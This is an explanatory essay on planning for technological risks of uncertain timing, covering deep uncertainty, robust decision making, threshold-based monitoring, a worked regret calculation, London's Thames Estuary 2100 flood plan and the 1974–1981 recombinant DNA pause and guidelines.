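# Preparing for high-impact technological risks whose timing is unknown

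## Deciding when nobody can say how likely or how soon

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a technology that could cause very large harm at an unknown date, or never. Examples include a quantum computer able to read today's encrypted traffic, a laboratory organism that spreads in the wild, and an AI system that helps a novice build a weapon. Specialists disagree about whether and when such harm will occur, and protective measures often take years to put in place. A government that waits for specialists to agree may act too late, but one that acts on every alarm will pay for protection against dangers that never arrive and delay useful work.

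Planners have two broad approaches to risks whose likelihood and timing are unknown. In prediction-based planning, they estimate which future is most likely, or which is worst after weighting its harm by its likelihood, and choose the policy that suits it. In preparedness-based policy, they choose measures that work tolerably in many futures and adjust them as evidence arrives. Most governments do some of both. The second approach developed in defence analysis, water management and climate policy, and it draws on older arguments about when to act on incomplete evidence.

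### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for the rest, and thought it usually arose because a situation was too unusual to belong to any such group. A fire insurer with records of a hundred thousand houses faces risk, because it can use those records to set a premium even though it cannot predict which house will burn. The first release of a new kind of organism involves uncertainty, because no comparable set of records exists.

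Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knight's. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the American research institute RAND, gave the definition that later writers adopted. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and disagreement counts even when each party is confident. For example, if one virologist is sure that the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic is 1% and another is sure that it is 40%, the minister they advise faces deep uncertainty.

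*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the field's main handbook, sorts problems by how much people know. Its scale runs from near-certainties, such as the mail delivery, through problems with usable odds, such as which supermarket queue to join, and problems with a handful of scenarios but no odds, to deep uncertainty, where there are very many plausible futures or people know only that they do not know. The serious mistake is to treat a deeply uncertain problem as if it had usable odds. The handbook gives the example of the rail tunnel under the English Channel. Most of the forecasting studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. More precise probabilities in those models would not have helped,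 because the models omitted the factors that mattered.

People can also claim deep uncertainty too easily. A reader replying to an essay by Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, argued that anyone who can list the scenarios can usually say something about which are likelier, and that some disagreements persist only because nobody has taken the time to talk them through. Kwakkel partly agreed, answering that not every decision involves deep uncertainty and that many problems mix deeply uncertain factors with others that ordinary risk analysis can handle. This seems true of dangerous technologies too. Engineers may understand very well how a failure would unfold but have no idea in which decade it would happen.

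### Two ways to plan

In prediction-based planning, which its critics call "predict-then-act", the analyst predicts the consequences of each option, puts a value on each consequence, weights the values by likelihood and picks the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues concede that when its assumptions hold, this is the only logically consistent way to decide.

They argue that these assumptions fail over the long term. Nobody knows the likelihood of the events that matter most, and experts consistently underestimate how often the world will surprise them. A policy designed around the best guess can do badly when the guess is wrong. The political problem may be the most serious of the three for governments. When the evidence fits many forecasts, each side will pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. Opponents can then defeat a sound policy by attacking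 the forecast behind it, without ever debating the policy's merits. Lempert (2025) gives a similar warning in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calling the quest for predictions counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems of this kind.

The alternative grew out of a quarrel at RAND in 1982. Argentina had landed troops on the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet faced a long voyage south. RAND had invested heavily in computer simulations of combat, and sceptics there challenged the modellers to predict the course of the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were meant for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody would trust the models' predictions. According to the handbook by Marchau and colleagues, they should have asked instead whether the models could help the British decide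 which forces to bring and how to use them.

Robust decision making, the method that came out of this debate, reverses the usual analysis by starting from a proposed policy. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions and look for the combinations of assumptions in which the policy misses its goals. They show these to the decision makers, who amend the policy and send it back for another round. A robust policy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures, though it need not be the best policy in any of them.

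*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. The analysts started with a standard, a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, rather than with detailed projections of the regional climate. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the existing reservoirs to fall short of that standard. The result is a line on a chart that separates "too dry" from "wet enough". Climate scientists then only have to judge which side of the line the future will fall on, which they can do with more confidence than they can forecast rainfall in detail. However, the line doesn't distinguish a slight shortfall from a disastrous one, and it applies only to the policy the analysts started from.

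The method takes time and money, and is not always worth it. Marchau and colleagues expect it to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the system is too complicated for experts to judge by intuition, and the decision-makers have many options. A ministry that can only permit or ban a technology, for example, will learn little from running a model ten thousand times.

Another worry is that seeking robustness encourages too much caution. The same reader of Kwakkel's essay pointed out that a government can make an economy very stable by driving it into stagnation. Kwakkel agreed that stability is not enough and that the results also have to be good.

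### What the tools do

Most of the other tools depend on monitoring. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker 2014) gives the standard design. Planners list the ways their plan could fail and choose signposts, which are quantities that indicate which future is arriving. For each signpost they set a threshold, the value at which somebody takes an action agreed in advance. They also carry out the studies and engineering design for that action, arrange the money and political support, and keep the results ready to use. Timing then matters much less, since reaching the threshold triggers the action. London's flood plan for the Thames estuary works this way. An if-then commitment applies the same idea to a developer or a regulator, who promises a specific safeguard if a specific capability or event appears. Agreeing on the threshold early also helps politically, because once it is reached, anyone who stands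 to lose from the action has a strong reason to dispute what it means.

Monitoring is useless if the response takes too long, and two of the tools address this problem. An inventory records what is exposed to a danger, where it is and who is responsible for it. An agency cannot replace a vulnerable component until it knows which of its systems contain it, and compiling that list can take up much of the time available. A stress test assumes that a severe event happens, whatever its likelihood, and examines how a system would cope. This reveals weak points while there is still time to repair them. RAND's older method of assumption-based planning does something similar on paper. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and ask which of them could fail during the plan's life.

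Reversible safeguards and flexible purchasing limit what a government loses if the danger turns out to be small. Officials can loosen or remove a reversible safeguard, such as a pause with an expiry date, at modest cost. In a flexible purchase, the government pays a modest fee now for the right to a large delivery later, or pays to keep a production line ready, and spends the rest only if the need appears.

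Planners call some of these "no-regret" measures, meaning that they are worth taking in every future considered. The label deserves some suspicion. An inventory takes staff time even if the danger never comes, so it is a no-regret measure only if it also has everyday uses.

### Older arguments about acting early

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a dilemma for societies deciding whether to act against a danger they do not yet understand. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what changes it needs. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

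Collingridge thought the solution lay in the kind of technology a society depends on, rather than in better prediction. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling believe later writers have neglected his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several options available, and he preferred many small units to a few large ones. He also wanted low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little, and short lead times, so that a correction takes effect soon. He applied these tests to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. Following his advice means giving up economies of scale.

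Outcomes since then have been better than the dilemma suggests. A later law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, examines some forty years of cases and finds that knowledge of a technology's risks and the ability to control them vary independently. A new technology can carry a familiar hazard, as when a new kind of factory emits substances whose behaviour chemists already understand. Conversely, chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when researchers discovered in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone. The article concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. It also predicts trouble where one name, such as "artificial intelligence", covers many different activities, because rules written for the name will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

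Many of the successes the article describes, though, involved fixing a problem after it had developed. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Acting late counts as success only where the damage done in the meantime can be repaired.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. He favoured resilience for most purposes and kept anticipation for dangers that people can predict well. He argued that a society that guards against a long list of imagined dangers will guess wrong about many of them, and will have spent the wealth and missed the experience it needs for the danger that does come.

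Wildavsky's argument relies on trial and error, which works only if society can survive the first error. It can usually survive a bad batch of a drug, but it may not survive a self-spreading organism. Walker expands Wildavsky's two choices to four. A government can plan for the worst case, which is expensive and can still fail if something unexpected happens. It can plan for a quick recovery, which means accepting some damage. It can also look for a fixed policy that holds up under a wide range of conditions, or for one designed to change as conditions do.

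The precautionary principle conflicts with Wildavsky's view, though how strongly depends on the version. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this, partly because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing without saying how much to do. The strong version is close to the 1998 Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and campaigners. The statement calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens harm, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that precautions carry dangers of their own. Banning a drug can kill people, as allowing it can, so a principle that forbids every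 risky option would forbid both.

Economists reached a more exact result about irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered choices such as whether to build on wild land when better information about its value is on the way. An owner who waits can still build later if the new information favors it, but an owner who builds now cannot get the wild land back. A planner who works only from today's average estimates will therefore build too readily, because those estimates leave out option value, the value of keeping the choice open.

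Option value does not always favour caution, because money spent on a permanent safeguard is hard to recover, just as a drained marsh is hard to restore. It counts against both irreversible harm and irreversible spending, and which matters more depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose an event would cost an unprepared country 100. Full preparation now costs 20 and prevents the harm. A partial start costs 3 now and prevents the harm only if a warning comes in time for the country to finish preparing, which costs another 12. If the warning comes too late, the country doesn't spend the 12 but loses the 100. The country can also wait. Experts put the chance of the event anywhere from 5% to 60%, and nobody can narrow that range.

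With *p* for the chance of the event and *q* for the chance that a warning comes in time, the average costs are:

- waiting: 100*p*
- full preparation: 20
- partial start: 3 + *p* × (12*q* + 100 × (1 − *q*))

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by regret, the gap between how a policy performs in a given future and how the best available policy would have performed there. Here each value of *p* counts as a future, and regret is the gap in average cost. A cautious planner looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

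| Warnings in time | Policy | Cost if *p* is 5% | Cost if *p* is 60% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Wait | 5.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 80% | Full preparation | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| 80% | Partial start | 4.5 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | Wait | 5.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 20% | Full preparation | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 20% | Partial start | 7.1 | 52.4 | 32.4 |

When warnings are usually timely, the partial start is the cheapest policy, or within a point of the cheapest, at every chance in the range. When warnings are usually late, it is nearly as bad as waiting, and full preparation is the safest choice. Full preparation replaces the partial start as the safest choice when the chance of a timely warning drops to about 53%.

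The value of keeping the choice open also depends on when warnings arrive. For an event with a 20% chance, waiting and full preparation both cost 20 on average. With timely warnings, the partial start costs 8.9, so the option is worth about 11. With late warnings, the partial start costs 19.5, so the option is worth 0.5.

*q* depends on how two durations compare. Warning time is the time between a usable signal and the harm. Lead time is how long a protective measure takes from decision to working order; in this example, only the work remaining after the partial start counts. Keeping options open is worthwhile when warning time exceeds lead time. If the remaining work takes eighteen months and signals tend to appear two years ahead, most warnings will come in time. If a shortage of contractors stretches the work to three years, the same signals will mostly come too late, even though nobody's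 forecast of the event has changed.

Governments can get an earlier signal through better monitoring, and they can shorten the work with inventories, designs prepared in advance and reserved factory capacity. If the event has a 30% chance, each increase of ten percentage points in *q* saves about 2.6 on average, nearly the full cost of the partial start.

The example leaves out false alarms, but including them does not change the result much. If false alarms also trigger the spending of 12 in half of the futures where nothing happens, the partial start's greatest regret with mostly timely warnings rises from about 1 to about 5, still well below that of full preparation.

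### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, would say that these methods only hide the probabilities. Someone who declines to pay 20 to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 20%. On this view, it is better to state the number and let others criticise it. Even Knight conceded that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone dealing with a single isolated case.

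Much of this objection is right, but people who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range, and a range can be enough to rank policies. If 80% of warnings are timely, the partial start is cheaper than waiting whenever the chance of the event is above 4.3%, so nobody whose estimate is between 5% and 60% has a reason to wait. The partial start is also cheaper than full preparation up to a chance of 57%, so experts who put the chance at 10% and at 50% can support the same plan.

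Helgeson notes that decision theorists have several rules of this sort, which represent belief by a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Lempert and colleagues are also willing to use probabilities, preferably late in the analysis, when few uncertainties remain, and they suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. When only 20% of warnings are timely, waiting is cheapest below a chance of about 17%, full preparation is cheapest above about 21%, and the partial start is cheapest only in between. The experts therefore need to say only whether the chance is clearly above or below one in five, rather than produce a probability.

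Where the range does not settle the matter, planners fall back on the regret rule, which has the fault of counting only the worst gap. A planner who is fairly sure that the chance is 10% would wait, at an average cost of 10, and would find it odd to spend 20 because somebody else's estimate goes up to 60%. Lempert and colleagues build on the statistician Leonard Savage's account of the rule in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage himself noted that the rule can also give too much weight to remote disasters, and that members of a group can manipulate it by lying about their beliefs.

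The choice also depends heavily on the ends of the probability range. When warnings mostly come late, full preparation has the smallest maximum regret only if the top of the range is above about 39%. If forecasters could show that the chance is at most 30%, the rule would again favor the partial start. Forecasters therefore still have a role in preparedness-based policy, and much of it is ruling out extreme probabilities.

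The example took *q*, the share of warnings that come in time, as known, but for a new technology it seldom is. The same rule can be applied to a range of values. If *q* could be anywhere between 20% and 80%, the greatest regret is about 32 for the partial start and 16 for full preparation. Under this rule, a government that does not know whether it will get a timely warning should prepare fully, as it would if it expected none.

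## The Thames Estuary plan: measured thresholds instead of forecast dates

London's flood planners are more likely to get timely warning than most people who prepare for disasters, because the sea rises by a few millimetres a year and the tide record at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, goes back to 1911. The hazard is natural rather than technological, but Thames Estuary 2100, the plan to protect the city until the end of the century, is one of the most thorough government uses of monitoring and thresholds.

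About 1.4 million people live behind the estuary's 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and its nine large barriers and gates. The best known is the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, a row of steel gates that the Environment Agency, England's flood defence body, closes against storm tides. Such structures take decades to replace. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, a catastrophic flood in 1953 created pressure for a barrier, planners chose the site in the late 1960s, and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984. A successor could take up to thirty years to build.

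Nobody knows how far the sea will rise. In its ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency adopted the highest of the main national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100, and promised to test the plan against a range of others. A later study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, summarised in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. Its estimates for 2300 range from 1.2 metres to more than 15 metres, with the highest figure applying if ice sheets prove unstable.

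Measurements do not yet show which sea level projection is right. The sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that pace it would rise only about 40 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. But the Agency found the recent rate comparable even to its highest projection, because most of the rise in that projection comes later in the century.

The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) rejects building immediately for the worst case because it would be expensive, damage the estuary, and risk creating a "white elephant" if the sea rises more slowly than predicted.

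### From a water level to a decision date

The general method is called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, assume that every policy will eventually stop meeting its goals, but that the timing is uncertain. Planners therefore work out a sequence of measures, each ready to replace the previous one when it fails, with branches where more than one measure could replace it.

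The first step was to list the options. The Agency dropped several early ideas, including narrowing the mouth of the estuary, which would not have lowered flood levels, and building a barrier downriver of Canvey Island, which would have cost too much and obstructed shipping. It kept four types of option: improving the existing defences, letting storm water spill into storage areas on the marshes, building a new barrier, and building a new barrier with locks.

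Planners then find the water level at which each option would stop being adequate. The Thames Barrier has two such limits. The first is the height of its gates, which are high enough to protect central London from a storm tide with a one in a thousand chance of occurring in any year. That storm tide gets higher as the sea rises. The second is how often the Barrier can close. The walls upstream keep out ordinary high tides, and the Agency closes the Barrier when a tide threatens to overtop them. Closures become more frequent as the sea rises, and the Agency expects to have too little time for maintenance if they average more than about 50 a year. Raising the upstream walls reduces the number of closures.

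The last step is to work backwards. Planners estimate when the water will reach the limit and subtract the lead time of the next measure:

decision date = year in which the limit arrives − lead time

Haasnoot and colleagues use the term "decision node" for the latest moment at which work can start without a gap in protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen 40 centimetres above its 2020 level, and that replacing the barrier takes thirty years.

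| Average rise per year | Limit arrives | Latest decision | Rise since 2020 by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 2100 | 2070 | 25 cm |
| 8 mm | 2070 | 2040 | 16 cm |
| 10 mm | 2060 | 2030 | 10 cm |
| 16 mm | 2045 | 2015 | already too late |

Every row has the same replacement barrier, and only the date changes. Similarly, for its real defences, the Agency has fixed the height that the walls must reach at each stage, and it moves the deadline when projections change. If the change is too large for a new deadline to be enough, the Agency can switch to another option.

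The planner could take a tide-gauge threshold from the table's last column, but would have to choose a figure without knowing which row is correct. Suppose the city decides to start building at 16 centimetres and the sea then rises by 10 millimetres a year. The sea reaches the threshold in 2036 and the new barrier opens in 2066, six years after the old one stopped being adequate. A threshold of 10 centimetres avoids this gap, but if the sea rises by only 5 millimetres a year, the new barrier opens thirty years before it is needed. Setting a threshold therefore still requires a forecast of how fast the sea will rise during the thirty years of work, but not for the rest of the century. The lead time also includes any years officials spend confirming the measurement.

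### What the reviews changed

In 2012 the Environment Agency named ten indicators, which it also called "triggers for change". Three are mean sea level, the height of extreme storm tides and peak river flows. Others cover the condition of the walls, how often and how reliably the barriers close, erosion, and the area of mudflat and saltmarsh. The rest cover development on the floodplain, planning decisions, and public and institutional attitudes to flood risk. The Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a cycle in which staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The 2012 plan also allows an earlier review if an indicator changes sharply.

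The first full update came in 2023, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what moved.

| Task | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

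Both changes came from revised assumptions, not from a crossed threshold. The ten-year review had already suggested that the upstream walls might need raising sooner, because the Agency had adopted a higher projection and a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. The decision on the Barrier moved earlier because officials wanted more time for planning and approval. They increased the lead time from twenty years to thirty, while the date when it would be needed stayed the same. The Agency also raised its allowance for planning downstream from five years to between ten and fifteen, so planning for the 2040 deadline there has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. Even a government that has studied the hazard carefully can act too late if it underestimates how long its own procedures take.

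Postponing the choice about the Barrier has had some value. In 2012 the two leading options were to upgrade the existing Barrier or build a new one at Long Reach, and both required the same work until 2070. People who disagreed about sea level in 2100 could therefore agree on what to do for the next sixty years. By 2023 that ranking no longer held. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, four of which have a very similar balance of cost and benefit. If ministers had chosen in 2012, they would have relied on a comparison that was out of date within eleven years.

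However, keeping the choice open means that the Agency needs rights to land for every option until ministers choose, in a region where land is scarce. This includes sites at Long Reach and Gravesend Reach, where the areas of interest together cover 11 square kilometres. The Agency wants the land secured by 2050.

The published 2040 deadline for deciding on a new barrier may be too late. According to The Greenwich Wire, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than anticipated, and Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that the structure was degrading faster as a result. If a new barrier takes the full thirty years, the decision is needed between 2020 and 2030, ten to twenty years before the published deadline.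 The Agency has promised to reassess all the options by 2030, which would be just in time for replacement in 2060. The Financial Times also reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The Agency responded that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

The expected cost has also grown. In 2012 the Agency estimated that all the end-of-century works would cost £6 billion to £7 billion, before inflation and contingency. The 2026 reports give a cost of £20 billion or more for a new barrier alone.

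### What makes a good signpost

Haasnoot and colleagues give five tests for a signpost and its threshold. The signpost must be measurable, and it must change early enough to leave time for the response. It should seldom give a false alarm or miss a real change. The people who have to act must find it convincing, and it must connect to how the responsible institution makes decisions.

Barrier closures pass the first test easily, since staff can count them, but they are prone to false alarms. By 18 February 2014 the gates had closed 43 times that season, and Carbon Brief found that 38 of those closures were for river flooding after heavy rain and only five for tides. The season ended with 50 closures, exactly the Environment Agency's limit, though in most years there had been five or fewer. The limit is an average over many years, because acting on a single year's count would have meant raising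 walls across London after one wet winter. Whether closures are becoming more frequent is also disputed. Carbon Brief saw a steady increase over the decades, but seven years later the Agency concluded that there had been no statistically significant increase. The Agency also found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over thirty years, but it could not rule out chance.

Lawrence, Bell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, their guidance for New Zealand councils. They point out that even the largest flood on record does not show that floods are getting worse, because that requires a comparison over many years. The flood trigger they tested was right more often than not, but they judged it too weak to justify an investment on its own. They recommend adding social and economic signals, or using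 the trigger alongside methods that do not rely on monitoring.

Another remedy is to monitor something closer to the cause. The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, tracks global mean sea level as well as the level on the Dutch coast, because the global figure contains less noise and should show a change sooner. For its storm-surge barriers, it counts alarms as well as closures because alarms are more frequent. But these measures are further from the damage people care about, so a minister may ignore a change in the global average and act only after a street floods, when much of the warning time has gone.

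An institution can also see a signal and do little about it. The Dutch programme has a Signal Group of ten experts, who gave early warning that the sea might rise faster than planners had assumed. Their warning led to more research, but by 2018 it had not sped up any work. Doing more research was easy, though also defensible because the signal was weak. Lawrence and colleagues advise councils to decide in advance who monitors, who reports and who acts, and to make these duties routine.

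The Thames plan has already had one small test of this kind. The Agency aims to keep at least 98% of the estuary's fixed defences in their required condition. The share fell from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5% at the ten-year review, and the Agency gave priority to repairing the substandard defences it maintains. For most of the others, it could only work with the owners. The Agency maintains 12% of the more than 3,000 walls and embankments, which make up 39% of the total length. In London, an 1879 Act lets it repair a neglected wall and charge the owner, but further down the estuary it has no express power to compel repairs.

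### Why this is a favourable case

Much of the plan depends on sea level, which affects the height of storm tides, the number of barrier closures and the loss of saltmarsh, so a single set of gauges informs most of the decisions. Thirty years' notice is possible because the sea does not rise by half a metre between one review and the next, whereas an AI system's score on the tests behind a capability threshold can jump with a single new model. The old defences also had more spare capacity than engineers had thought, which gave the planners decades to prepare.

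Ice sheets are the main exception to gradual change. If they became unstable, the sea could rise far faster during the lead time than at any point in the gauge record, and a threshold derived from that record would trigger action too late. The Agency accepts that it may, much later, have to convert the barrier into a barrage that shuts out the tide permanently, and a rise of 15 metres might well overwhelm that too.

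The plan also benefits from having one agency write it, check the indicators and operate the Barrier, because nobody has to persuade a rival body that a threshold matters. That advantage is weaker for the walls. At a meeting with Agency staff, engineers from the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) discussed whether raising the walls would require new legislation and a special body to carry out the work, both of which would add to the lead time.

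## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: research halted before harm is shown

The Environment Agency can change its deadlines as tide gauge readings change. Biologists who worried in the early 1970s about transferring genes between species had nothing comparable to measure, because most of the organisms they feared did not exist yet. They postponed the experiments that looked most dangerous, resumed most of the work under strict rules, and loosened the rules as results came in. In 2024 another group of biologists called for restraint over mirror life, for which the same approach may not be safe.

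### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. By 1974 they could splice genes from a frog or a fruit fly into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A new piece of DNA might therefore spread from a laboratory into people, animals or plants.

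Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter with eleven signatures, in July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before linking ordinary animal DNA to the same kind of bacterial DNA. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

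The pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up a committee to work on both, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Nobody could enforce the letter. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier because the field was small, several of its leaders had signed, and the wait was short.

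### Matching the barrier to the risk

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out four levels of containment and the experiments that belong in each. Protection was to be "greater at the beginning" and then adjusted as methods improved and estimates of risk changed.

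| Level | An experiment at this level | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from primates into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
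| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

In June 1976, NIH turned the scheme into guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a building designed for epidemic pathogens. They graded biological containment separately, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had become poorly able to live in the gut after decades in the laboratory. EK2 used a K-12 strain that geneticists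 had weakened further, so that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 used an EK2 strain that tests in animals and other natural settings had also shown to be weak.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built the first EK2 strain. It could not make its cell wall without a chemical that the human gut does not supply, and bile salts killed it. Researchers could trade physical barriers against biological ones. For most primate DNA, they could use either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

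A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so a 100-millilitre spill would release 100 billion cells, and the EK2 standard allowed up to 1,000 of them to perpetuate the foreign DNA. For a ten-litre spill the figure is 100,000, which helps to explain the limit on volume. A thousand weakened bacteria would be tolerable if harm required a large dose or a healthy host strain, but not if a single survivor could multiply unchecked.

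### How NIH loosened the guidelines

The first large relaxation took effect in January 1979. It exempted several classes of experiment, such as joining DNA from species that already exchange genes, and lowered the containment required for many others. NIH director Donald Fredrickson and Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary above him, approved the changes after a public hearing and advice from NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

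Much of the evidence concerned the host bacterium, K-12. Specialists in gut infections had met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and reviewed trials in which volunteers swallowed K-12 and it soon disappeared from their guts. Researchers had also tried and failed to turn K-12 into a pathogen by adding genes known to cause disease. The meeting's chairman reported to NIH that foreign DNA would not make K-12 cause an epidemic. Some participants objected that this left open whether hardier gut bacteria could pick up the DNA from K-12 before it died.

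Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested one of the original fears. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* inside a P4 laboratory. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily and a blood test can detect even a slight infection. Mice that swallowed the live bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some preparations of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected without the bacteria, but much less readily than the virus did. After these results appeared in 1979, NIH moved most K-12 experiments down to P1 in January 1980 and exempted most of them altogether in 1981.

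In 1982 the advisory committee considered a proposal to make all the guidelines voluntary. The biologist David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-wrote it. The committee kept the guidelines compulsory for NIH-funded researchers, but NIH replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case approval.

NIH could loosen the rules in steps because each kind of experiment had its own containment level, so a finding about one kind changed only that level. The strictest laboratories also let researchers test safely whether such strict containment was necessary. A complete ban would have prevented the polyoma test and left the fear as strong as it was in 1974.

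The rules were also easy to amend. The director could publish a proposed change, collect comments, consult the committee and sign it. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, but none became law. If one had, any relaxation that conflicted with it would have needed a majority in both houses. Legislators would have had to vote to weaken protection against something that had frightened the public. The guidelines were still easy to change in the 1990s, and the Federal Register (1994) lists twelve amendments between March 1990 and October 1993.

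That flexibility came with limited coverage. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Private companies could ignore them, although most said they would comply. NIH could also loosen the guidelines on poor evidence, and the objections at Falmouth show that the evidence was not always complete.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

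Scientists were judging their own work. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists forming their own fire brigade, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Defenders reply that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and that few outsiders could have assessed the experiments in 1975. NIH then made the rules stricter than the conference had proposed, and in 1978 Califano enlarged the advisory committee and brought in more people from outside biology. Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a small independent check by appointing a panel of residents to examine Harvard's plans for a high-containment laboratory. After several months of hearings, the panel approved the research with a few extra precautions.

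The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, partly because they had less than four days to agree on laboratory safety. A treaty banning such weapons came into force the following month, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme. The omission of weapons seems to me the most serious gap, because air locks and weakened bacteria offer no protection against a government that wants a dangerous organism.

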